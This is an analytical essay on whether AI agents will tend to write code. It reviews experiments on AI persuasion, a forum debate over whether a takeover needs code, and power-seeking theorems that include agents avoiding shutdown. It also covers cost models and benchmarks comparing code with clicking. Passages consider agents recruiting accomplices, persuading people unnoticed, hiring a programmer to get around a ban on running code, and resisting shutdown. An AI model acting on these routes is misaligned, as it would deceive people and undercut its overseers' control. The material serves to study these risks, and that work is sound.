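In some conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, it used such tactics in 30 per cent of its replies when it had this instruction and in 9 per cent when it had only the hidden aim. But the instruction made no significant difference to how often people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign. Counting a model's manipulative remarks is therefore a poor way to estimate how much help it could get.

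### From a petition to an accomplice

None of these systems was trying to recruit help for a plan of its own, and a signature or a few pence is far less than the help Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. One result suggests that effort is harder to obtain than agreement. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants could click up to 100 times to raise more money for the cause. Talking to the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a single petition about child poverty.

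The effects also fade. The researchers who had tested the debaters contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about politics. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. An accomplice in a long project would probably need many conversations, and these experiments don't show whether repetition would sustain the effect.

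It is unclear how much secrecy would help an agent. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so people can be persuaded even when they expect it. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two experiments with 3,208 people that short warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 48 per cent. Without a good warning, people may notice very little. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping assistants on 2,012 people and found that the assistants could steer them towards sponsored products largely unnoticed.

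An agent has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. The researchers paid people to take part. In the comparison with debaters, the AI wrote no code, but it reached participants through a web application built for the study. An agent could use email or an existing chat service instead, but most people don't spend nine minutes reading political arguments from a stranger. This may help to explain why the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by Inside Privacy, found little evidence that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale, despite measurable effects in experiments.

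An agent that wants a few accomplices doesn't need to change the average person's opinion. If one person in 100,000 would agree to a serious and illegal request, an agent that approached a million people would find about ten accomplices. It would also have revealed its request to about 999,990 people who refused, some of whom would call the police. For such a plan, how many people would agree and how many would report the request matter more than an average shift in opinion, and the experiments measure neither.

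### A harder route

AprilSR worried that people would come to think of tasks unrelated to code as safe. Not Relevant responded by asking for an example of a catastrophe that didn't involve code "at some point" and wasn't "pretty convoluted". The replies didn't really meet this challenge. Kokotajlo named persuasion as a means but didn't explain how it would lead to catastrophe. AprilSR had no particular scenario to offer. The commenter mruwnik could imagine one-off doomsday schemes, but no way for an AI that couldn't generate code to take control.

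Convoluted plans are less likely to work because each extra step can fail. If a plan without code has ten steps, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If writing code cuts it to five equally risky steps, the chance rises to 33 per cent. In that case, an agent that can program should do so, and anyone predicting how a catastrophe would happen should expect it to involve code. But an 11 per cent chance of success without code is still far too high to ignore.

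This answer is also limited, because it works only if the harder route exists. Concert promoters put on concerts without programming every week, but nobody in the thread described a takeover without code in enough detail for others to check whether it could work. So for takeover, these arguments cast doubt on Not Relevant's claim that programming is necessary, but they don't refute it.

The words "at some point" also make the challenge easier for Not Relevant to win than it looks. A plan that takes years and involves thousands of people will almost certainly include some new code, just as it will include a few train journeys, but that doesn't make the code necessary.

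AprilSR's worry doesn't depend on settling this. If a developer stops an agent from running programs but leaves it with an email account and a budget, the agent can still hire a programmer.

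## Why being useful does not settle what an agent will do

The two sides so far have argued about which plans would work. A third group of writers argues that even if a means would help with nearly any goal, it doesn't follow that most agents will use it. They write mainly about power, because many predictions that AI agents will take control from people assume that power helps with almost everything. They say little or nothing about programming, so this section's conclusions about programming are inferences from their work.

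### From helping to doing

Thorstad finds three different theses in discussions of instrumental convergence:

1. Goal Realization: several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things of this kind.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

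In defining convergence, Bostrom asserts the first thesis and infers the second from it. To challenge that inference, Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The example also separates the second thesis from the third. Most people want their monthly pay, few would rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

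An agent can also decline to pursue something useful because it would take too much time. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology first would only delay the delivery.

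Moral objections are much less likely to stop an agent from programming than from seeking power. A script that renames invoices harms nobody, and a person who would never rob a bank has no qualms about using a spreadsheet. For a small job, though, writing a program may still take more effort than it saves.

Scruples matter again when the program would do harm. Suppose the pie agent could write a program that floods a rival bakery with false orders. If it cares about the rival's staff, it has a reason to refuse, similar to Thorstad's reason to leave the bank alone. But it would have the same reason not to place the false orders by telephone. Scruples about harm therefore help us predict whether an agent will do harm, but not whether it would use code to do so.

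Even the first thesis is less clear than it looks. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments for instrumental convergence need to explain what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, then writing a script to rename invoices doesn't promote that goal when clicking is already certain to work.

### Why most goals favour open options

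In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues give the best-known mathematical argument about what most goals favour. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible over time. They ask what optimal policies have in common across most ways of assigning rewards to states.

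*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal post on the same theory, uses an agent that can eat candy, eat a chocolate bar or hug a friend. (MDPs are Markov decision processes, the standard name for models of this type.) Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and has to make its choice in this order:

```
start --- left ---- hug
      \
       -- right --- candy
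                \
                 -- chocolate
```

There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings. The hug gets the highest reward in two of them, so going left is best in those two and going right is best in the other four. Swapping the hug's reward with the candy's turns each assignment in which left is best into a different one in which right is best, so right must be best in at least as many assignments as left. With ten sweets on the right instead of two, going right would be best in ten out of every eleven assignments.

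Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if one branch contains a copy of everything in the other, and the agent can't reach either branch by another route, then at least as many reward assignments favour the larger branch. They also define the power of a state *s*:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and V*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that leads to just one ending has power 1/2, a state with a free choice of two endings has 2/3, and a state with a free choice of three has 3/4.

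Shutdown is a single outcome that an agent can't leave, so for most reward functions, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best to avoid it. But Turner and colleagues proved this only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, and they say their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later found the same tendency in many other kinds of decision-making, as long as altering a setting, such as the goal, can change what the agent chooses.

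The theorems give an agent a reason to keep its access to programming, because access leaves more options open, but much less reason to write a program. In the example, going right leaves the agent free to choose chocolate but doesn't make that choice likely. An agent that kept access to a shell for years and never used it would be consistent with the result.

Even gaining access can waste time. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can go to a state from which it can reach three lasting outcomes, or straight to a state from which it can reach only two of them. The first state has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But with random rewards, going there is best only a third of the time, because the agent usually prefers one of the two outcomes it could have reached directly. Setting up a shell would be a similar detour for an agent that only needs the bulk-rename command.

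### What a count of goals can tell us

Thorstad first objects that the conclusion Turner and colleagues argue for is not the one needed to justify the fear of catastrophe. They conclude that agents will resist shutdown and put themselves in a good position to achieve their goals. But an agent could put itself in a good position in order to save the whales. To conclude that it would disempower humanity, we need to know what its goals are and what it would do to achieve them.

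His second objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep in various ways but can never leave. Dreamland now contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go there, we have an easy way to keep them harmless. But if they would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict their behaviour.

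The same problem arises if we count programs. An agent with a shell can write millions of different programs, and if each leads to a different outcome, access to a shell looks very valuable. But if the agent cares only whether the invoices have the right names, all the programs that rename them correctly are worth the same to it. How many options programming adds therefore depends on which differences the agent cares about, and we can't learn that by counting programs.

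Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if we shuffled them. Suppose Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. He would rob her if we swapped the numbers, but that doesn't show he could easily have had those values. If we added many other crimes he might commit against her to the list of options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more dangerous than before.

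This is a strong objection to treating a share of possible goals as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, since they note that designers try to specify good rewards. But because people choose agents' goals, the case that programming is convergent may be stronger. A goal drawn at random from all possible goals might concern the shape of one sand dune. People are more likely to give an agent work with invoices, orders and spreadsheets, which is much better suited to code. So programming could be useful for most of the goals that agents actually have, even if it isn't for most possible goals.

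### An agent with random desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents them by a function *D* that gives every possible world *W* (a complete way that history might go) a number for how well it satisfies her. She chooses the act *A* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*A*) = sum over all worlds of *D*(*W*) × P_A(*W*)

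where P_A(*W*) is how likely she thinks *W* is if she does *A*. Gallow then draws her desires at random, subject to three conditions. We expect every world to satisfy her equally well, she is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and knowing how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

It follows that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more acts, however, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three such tendencies.

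Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a bell curve, the spread in how much she might like an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 1 for an act that is certain to lead to one world, and √(4 × 1/16), or 1/2, for an act that is equally likely to lead to any of four. The certain act is therefore more likely both to be her favourite and to be her least favourite. The tendency can be slight. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

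Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes in all and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she should take today's only one time in ten. But this tendency need not protect her. Gallow describes a game in which she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, she is much more likely to play, because more plans begin that way.

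The third tendency is for the agent to keep its present desires, at least in many simple decisions, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources or better technology. He suspects that new technology often makes the future less predictable, which would count slightly against acquiring it.

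Technology is the closest thing to programming in Gallow's analysis, and the best objection in the comments on an online draft of his paper was about technology. A reader compared plans that make a million small changes to the world with plans that start with "improve-technology" and then make 999,999 larger changes. Gallow's proof implies that Sia is as likely to prefer any given plan of the first kind as any given plan of the second. The reader answered that, for almost every set of desires, her best plan could still begin by improving technology, even though the later steps would vary.

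Gallow had already told this reader that more plans may follow a step that opens up new choices, but that those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be stronger. The reader then proposed a version with no uncertainty and the same number of available actions throughout, so that neither effect would apply.

The answer in that version depends on whether Sia values similar outcomes similarly. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes a nearly identical one. On that assumption, larger changes take her to different worlds, but she has no more reason to expect a favourite among them. Other readers found the assumption implausible, and it fits the pie agent poorly. An agent that wants to supply 50 million pies would presumably prefer 49 million to 10 million, so it benefits from anything that brings it closer to 50 million,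 as an ordering program might. Gallow's failure to find a general tendency towards technology is therefore only weak evidence against programming as a means to goals like this.

His warning about the word "likely" applies more widely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, programming might be the most popular of a hundred ways to reach a goal even if agents choose it only 5 per cent of the time.

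### When power depends on the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He describes a position by the set of lotteries it offers, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, because it can't do worse there and may do better, and it picks at random when indifferent.

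Suppose a developer offers an agent a place to run code, and accepting has no drawbacks. The agent keeps every option it had and may gain new ones, so if we know nothing about its goal, we should expect it to accept more often than not. But an agent with a narrow goal may gain nothing if its existing tools are already certain to achieve it.

Tools that would be useful to an agent usually have drawbacks too. A shell, for example, takes time to set up, and an agent that requests one may be supervised more closely. Tarsney acknowledges that most if not all choices involve such tradeoffs. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which positions agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

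His proof uses two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, they work like this. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Now take two agents. The first is easy to please, and would be fully satisfied with any outcome except one. The second is hard to please, and wants one particular outcome and nothing else. Their chances of getting what they want are:

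| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would let us predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

An agent might have to choose between a place to run code and an experienced purchasing clerk. If it will be content as long as nothing goes badly wrong, it may prefer the clerk, who might notice a mistaken order. If only record sales will satisfy it, it may prefer a program that can handle a thousand shops. Both choices could be equally rational, and knowing that programming is useful for most goals wouldn't tell us which kind of agent we had.

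Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide to what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For most goals, taking that power would then be the better choice unless doing so had very serious drawbacks or the agent already expected to do well without it. This bears on Not Relevant's claim about takeover. If writing code were the way to near-absolute power, many agents might have a reason to do it, perhaps even at considerable risk. An ordering program does not give an agent such power, so this argument does not support the broader claim about large goals.

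### How much of the claim survives

The claim that capable agents will often program when they can holds up fairly well against these objections. Writing a harmless script takes little effort and rarely conflicts with anything else the agent values. Programming doesn't have to be useful for every possible goal, because people tend to give agents tasks that suit it. Tarsney points out that an agent might be averse to some kinds of action even when they are useful. If we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. But developers train current models to write code, so an attraction to programming seems more likely.

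Widespread programming by agents also wouldn't confirm the argument from usefulness, because they might program out of habit from training. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, when there were plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent with a lot of programming practice could similarly write a script even when a menu command would achieve its goal faster.

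The claim that agents without access to programming will try to get it is harder to defend, because the expected benefit must outweigh the effort and the risk of failure, as in Gallow's billion-dollar example. Asking the developer for a shell may be worthwhile for many goals. But if the agent would have to break through a restriction, its scruples matter even when the program it wants to run is harmless. An agent that respects its developer's decisions might leave the restriction alone even if a shell would be very useful to it.

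Neither claim implies a catastrophe, which would require an agent to want something harmful enough or to be willing to do enough harm in pursuit of its goal. Writing a program to order flour isn't evidence that an agent meets either condition.

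## When writing a program is the cheapest means

An agent that is free to write a program still has to decide whether the program is worth the effort, which depends largely on how often it will need the result. Suppose the pie agent wants a one-page sales report on each shop it supplies. It could pay a bookkeeper to write the reports, subscribe to a service that produces them from the shops' sales records, or write its own program.

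Each means has a fixed cost *F*, which the agent pays once before it gets any reports, and a marginal cost *m*, which it pays for every report. The total cost of *N* reports is therefore:

*F* + *mN*

The prices in this example are illustrative. Finding a bookkeeper and explaining the job costs $5, and each report then costs $15. The service costs $50 to set up and $0.50 per report. The program costs $300 to write and test, and $0.01 per report.

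| Reports | Hiring people | Buying a service | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $50.50 | $300.01 |
| 4 | $65 | $52 | $300.04 |
| 511 | $7,670 | $305.50 | $305.11 |
| 10,000 | $150,005 | $5,050 | $400 |

The break-even point between two means is the difference in their fixed costs divided by the difference in their marginal costs. Between the bookkeeper and the service it is 45/14.50, or about 3.1 reports, and between the service and the program it is 250/0.49, or about 510.2. Hiring is therefore cheapest for up to 3 reports, buying for 4 to 510, and programming for 511 or more. If AI cuts the cost of writing the program to $60, programming is cheapest from 21 reports.

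Researchers have measured break-even points far below 511, but they compared writing a program with a different alternative, in which an agent does the task itself every time and somebody pays for the language model's reasoning at each step. According to *Agentic Compilation* (2026), a paper on automating websites, the total cost of such an agent is proportional to the number of runs, whereas a program written once costs almost the same however often it runs. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three language models write programs for seven kinds of task, such as adding calendar events on a phone. The programs that worked repaid the cost of writing them after about 2 to 16 uses. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares programs that check a web agent's work with a language model that judges each case afresh. The median break-even point was 10 or 12 checks,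 depending on the model, with a range from 2 to 36.

An agent that would otherwise click through the same task repeatedly should write a program quite early. It has less reason to do so if someone already sells the result for 50 cents.

### Convergence and necessity in dollars

In this cost model, we can measure programming's convergence by the share of goals whose cheapest plan includes writing a program. Programming is necessary for a goal if every plan without it is impossible or needs more resources than the agent has.

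Whether a goal requires an agent to write a program can depend on how much money the agent has. For 10,000 reports, the service would cost about 13 times as much as the agent's own program. An agent with $5,050 could still pay for the service, but one with only $1,000 could buy no more than 1,900 reports, so it would have to write the program.

A different weakness of the measure of convergence is that it depends on how we count goals. Imagine 100 goals, of which 90 need 2 reports each, nine need 100 each and one needs 10,000. If the program costs $300, programming is cheapest for only one goal in 100. But that goal accounts for 90 per cent of all the reports, and for 9 per cent of the money spent if everyone uses the cheapest means. If the program costs $60, programming is cheapest for 10 per cent of the goals, which account for 98 per cent of the reports.

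At the higher price, programming just meets Arbital's suggested threshold of 90 per cent if we count reports, but falls far short if we count goals. Both counts are valid, since counting requests measures how often an agent will respond to one by writing code, while counting results measures how much of the world's office work programs could do.

Whether writing a program is cheapest also depends on how the work is divided into goals. If 100 customers each want 100 of the 10,000 reports, each customer does best to buy its 100 reports for $100, and nobody writes a program. Together they pay $10,000 for work that one program could do for $400. A software company can profit from this gap. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) explain in *The Customer Is the Builder* that a seller, unlike a customer who builds only for itself, can spread the cost of development over many customers.

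### What the simple model omits

Malo and colleagues also make a fuller comparison. Besides the price, the buyer's costs include connecting the service to other systems, administering it and being locked in to the seller. The builder's costs include writing the software, checking it, moving data to it, hosting it, maintaining it and dealing with its failures. Several of these costs can move the break-even point a long way.

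The $300 figure applies only if the first attempt works. In Ming and colleagues' experiments, nine of 20 attempts failed. With one of the models, the median failed attempt used more than six times as many tokens (the units of text developers pay for when using a language model) as the median successful one, though the failures included harder tasks. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) found a similar pattern with programs for robots. The median successful attempt cost $6.69, but the whole project cost $55 per finished program because so much money went on failures.

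If an agent keeps trying until a program works, and each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, Ming and colleagues put the expected cost at:

*C* + (1/*p* − 1) × *C*_fail

Here *C* is the cost of a successful attempt and *C*_fail is the cost of a failed one. If both are $300 and half of all attempts fail, the expected cost is $600, and programming is cheaper than the service only for 1,123 or more reports.

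An agent can make a program more likely to be worth writing by doing the task once first. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had an agent write programs from written instructions alone. Writing a program and running it once typically used 24 per cent more tokens than doing the task directly. On ten tasks, a program gave a wrong answer without producing an error. The researchers then let the agent turn the record of one completed run into a program, leaving steps that needed judgment to the language model. Later runs of the same request used 81 per cent fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74 per cent fewer with Claude Opus 4.8. Across all tasks, the programs saved as many tokens as it took to create them after 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus.

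A program's upkeep can matter more than the cost of writing it. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a common rule of thumb that 60 to 80 per cent of a program's lifetime cost comes after its initial development. The rule goes back to studies from around 1980, so it is a rough guide at best. At 70 per cent, the $300 program needs another $700 of upkeep, and the break-even point rises from 511 reports to 1,939. If AI then cuts the cost of writing to $60 but leaves upkeep at $700, the break-even point is still 1,449. It falls from 511 to 21 only if upkeep becomes cheap as well. Klotz expects agents to take over some upkeep, such as routine repairs, but thinks people will still have to do much of the work on security, quality and changing requirements.

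Some changes make a program useless, such as a redesign of a website it relies on. An agent that has to spend $300 on a new program after every 500 reports pays 61 cents per report. Programming would then never become cheaper than using the service, however many reports the agent needed.

Delay adds to the cost of whichever means is slower. If the program takes two days longer to set up than the service, and each day without reports costs $50, programming is cheaper only for 715 reports or more. Klotz notes that agents can write a well-specified application quickly, but connecting it to a company's existing systems may still take a long time because people have to agree on how the systems will share data. For very large jobs, people are the slower means. A bookkeeper who writes 50 reports a day would need 200 working days to write 10,000.

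The cost model also assumes that anyone who can pay for a means can use it, but some agents have nowhere to run code, and an agent with a shell but no way to make payments may have to program. Firms face such limits too. Klotz points to European rules for banking, critical infrastructure and medical devices, which require certificates and records that established software sellers have spent years preparing. Someone may also have to defend the result and answer for it, which *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) says ordinary cost comparisons leave out. Makers of coding agents disclaim responsibility for the code, so a firm can't pass the blame to them when its own program fails.

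Finally, a supplier may refuse to continue. Suppose the agent needs 400 reports, which would cost $250 from the service or $304 with a program it writes itself. If the service closes the agent's account after 200 reports, the agent will have spent $150 and must spend another $302 to write the program and produce the rest, for a total of $452. Writing the program at the start is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of such a closure is above about 27 per cent.

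Writing the program doesn't remove this kind of dependence. Klotz argues that firms that build software with AI come to depend on the companies that supply the models, though he thinks changing model suppliers is easier than replacing a large software product. An agent usually depends on such a company to run. But a finished program need not use AI, so it may keep producing the reports even if the model supplier withdraws, though the agent could no longer repair it.

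### Why firms make some things and buy others

Economists have studied a version of this choice since the 1930s. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when people could arrange all production by trading with one another. Within a firm, an employee moves to another department because a manager says so, not because prices have changed. Coase argued that firms exist because "there is a cost of using the price mechanism". A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange.

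A firm avoids some of these costs by replacing many contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This is especially useful when a buyer needs someone's services for a long period but can't yet say exactly what the work will be. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main requirements in advance.

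Coase argued that one giant firm doesn't make everything because managing becomes more expensive as a firm grows, and managers make more mistakes in deciding where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making the exchange on the market or having another firm organise it.

Oliver Williamson later pointed out that some assets are worth much more in one relationship than anywhere else. A bakery that has rebuilt all its records around one supplier's software is in a weak position when the supplier raises its price. Economists call this the hold-up problem, which gives a firm a reason to make such things itself even if buying them looks cheaper at first.

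The pie agent can make what it needs by writing a program or buy it by subscribing to the service. Hiring can be either making or buying. Hiring a freelance bookkeeper who charges per report is a market purchase, while a clerk on the payroll who does whatever the agent needs that day is much closer to Coase's employee. The $15 price of a report leaves out some of the cost of dealing with the freelancer, such as asking for corrections and arguing about what the job included.

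AI agents make it cheaper both to make things and to buy them, so we can't predict from Coase's theory alone which will grow. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and agreeing contracts, but they also expect new problems, including congestion and prices that are harder to compare. *The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that lower transaction costs may lead firms to do less for themselves, except where they have highly specific systems and records that are costly to move.

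A buyer can also purchase several components and join them, instead of building everything or buying a finished product. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that this used to cost more than buying a complete product, because somebody had to connect the parts and handle the errors, and that agents can now do that work cheaply. An agent that joins two services will often write a few lines of code to pass data from one to the other. By the measure of convergence above, that plan includes programming, even though the agent bought nearly everything in it. As components become cheaper to buy and join, the result could therefore be more small programs and fewer large ones.

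Software sellers can also use AI to cut their costs. Klotz expects most of them to spend the savings on new features. But if the reporting service cut its price from 50 cents to 5 cents a report, writing a program would become cheaper at 251 reports instead of 21, even if the program cost only $60 to write.

### What coding agents cost in 2026

Actual prices suggest that $60 is a generous allowance for a small program. Anthropic says that its coding agent, Claude Code, costs business customers an average of about $13 per developer for each day of use, and less than $30 for 90 per cent of users. If the reporting program took one average day of use to write, and nothing else had to be paid for, even a single report would cost less by programming ($13.01) than from the bookkeeper ($20).

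This is a strong point in favour of programming, but the $13 covers only the AI, not the pay of the developer who instructed it and checked its work, or any later maintenance. As writing code gets cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total.

Spending on coding agents has risen even though the price of a given piece of work has fallen. An earlier version of the same guidance, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, gave an average of $6 a day in 2025. Yet Malo and colleagues report that the lowest cost of solving at least 60 per cent of the tasks in Aider, a standard set of coding exercises, fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025. Spending has probably risen because people now give agents more work and longer jobs. They can also run several agents at once, and Anthropic estimates that a team of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session.

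Some firms have found token bills hard to predict. Newcomer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Starts to Fade as Companies Eye Agentic Coding Costs* describes the first token budget at the software company Salesforce as "an almost absurd underestimate". According to Computer Weekly's *Gartner: AI coding agents will cost more than real developers*, 23 per cent of technology leaders spend $200 to $500 per developer per month on tokens, and 6 per cent of organisations pay more than $2,000. The analyst firm Gartner forecasts that token costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The forecast covers total spending, so it could come true even if each program became cheaper to write.

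### Building instead of buying

A McKinsey survey suggests that cheaper programming has begun to change what firms buy. The consultancy collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Malo and colleagues report that 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Asianet Newsable's *Firms use AI agents to build software, ditching vendors* reports that the figure was nearly half among the firms McKinsey rated as high performers in AI, and 31 per cent among the rest. About one in five organisations said that running costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI.

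A firm counts towards the 32 per cent even if it skipped one small feature and went on buying everything else. The survey also didn't check whether the replacements worked. McKeon's *The build vs. buy shift* reports that 35 per cent of 817 customers and builders who use Retool had replaced at least one purchased tool. But Retool sells software for building such tools, so its customers are more likely than most to have done this.

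National figures show no general move away from buying software. In the United States, programs that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0 per cent of software investment in 2022 to 13.3 per cent in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent. These figures could miss such a move, because government statisticians value a firm's own software by what it pays its developers, and that value stays the same if the same developers write twice as much with the help of agents.

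Writing software can progress much faster than making it dependable. In the autumn of 2026, the developers of the Craft suite used coding agents to begin open-source replacements for 12 well-known products, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. Malo and colleagues counted over 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days. In the project's own plans, the typical application was rated only 50 per cent ready for real work.

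Most people who build software for their own organisation attempt much less. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 respondents described what they build in-house. About 77 per cent write small scripts and 63 per cent make internal tools for their team, but only 18.6 per cent are replacing a paid supplier. The respondents were developers who chose to take part, so they program more than most people do. Even among them, programming seems common mainly for small jobs that no existing product covers, and much less common as a substitute for products firms can buy.

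## Measured results: code against clicks and ready-made tools

A coding agent may succeed because it writes code, or because it runs on a better model or follows a better plan. To separate these causes, researchers have compared an agent's results under different restrictions on how it may act. Some agents could still choose between code and other means, but the researchers were measuring what code achieves and the resources it uses, not which means agents prefer.

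### Programs that call ready-made tools

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares ways for 17 language models to call the same ready-made tools. Usually a model writes one call at a time, as plain text or in JSON, a standard format for structured data. With CodeAct, the paper's alternative, the model writes a short Python program that calls the tools.

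The format made little difference for a single call. Most models did about as well with code as with the other formats, or better. But the newest version of GPT-4 at the time got 83 per cent of calls right with JSON and 77 per cent with code.

Code had a clearer advantage on 82 harder tasks, which usually needed several tools and covered areas such as finance and travel planning. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4 per cent of them with code, 53.7 per cent with text and 52.4 per cent with JSON. It also took about two fewer turns on average with code. A program can repeat a call for every item in a list and pass one tool's output straight to another, while a model that writes single calls needs a new turn for each call.

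Code had the highest or joint-highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. Weaker models gained little. None of the open-source models solved more than 16 per cent of the harder tasks in any format, and Claude Instant did better with JSON than with code.

The agents had at most ten turns per task. An agent that makes one call per turn is more likely to reach that limit, so with more turns GPT-4 might have completed some of the tasks it failed without code. CodeAct's programs also relied on tools that other people had written, so an agent using CodeAct was combining two means, programming and ready-made tools.

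### Adding a programmer to a screen operator

Much office software has no ready-made tools for an agent to call, which leaves clicking and typing as the main alternative to code. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can use either. An orchestrator, a model that plans but doesn't operate the computer itself, splits the user's request into subtasks and gives each one to one of two other models. A programmer writes and runs scripts, and corrects them when they fail, which would suit a subtask such as resizing every image in a set of nested folders. A screen operator looks at a screenshot, makes one click or keystroke, and looks again, which would suit pressing a button on a website. When the subtask is finished, the orchestrator receives a summary and a new screenshot, and decides what to do next.

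The researchers tested CoAct-1 on OSWorld, a set of 369 everyday tasks on a Linux computer. It completed 60.76 per cent of them. Its strongest screen-only rivals, Agent S2.5 and GTA-1, completed 55.98 and 53.07 per cent. CoAct-1 averaged 10.15 steps per completed task, while GTA-1 averaged 15.22.

These rivals also used different models and designs, so code can't take all the credit. A better test is what happened when Song and colleagues removed either the programmer or the screen operator from CoAct-1. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

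| Tasks | Code only | Screen only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 40.88 | 43.50 | 64.80 |
| Browser, email and video player | 16.17 | 58.80 | 66.51 |
| Image editor and code editor | 53.06 | 69.38 | 71.82 |
| Operating system | 62.50 | 79.16 | 75.00 |
| Several applications at once | 29.63 | 35.68 | 47.87 |
| All tasks | 35.73 | 50.68 | 60.76 |

Adding the programmer helped most with office documents, where success rose by 21 points. Success rose by only 2 points in the image and code editors, and fell by 4 points on operating system tasks, a difference of one task out of 24.

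The operating system result is surprising because jobs like managing files seem well suited to scripts. This may be because the screen-only version could open a terminal window and type commands into it. If so, it wasn't entirely without code.

In the same test, the screen-only version of CoAct-1 took 11.20 steps per completed task, so adding code saved only about one step. Most of CoAct-1's five-step advantage over GTA-1 must therefore have come from something else. Code alone took just 1.14 steps per completed task, but it completed far fewer tasks.

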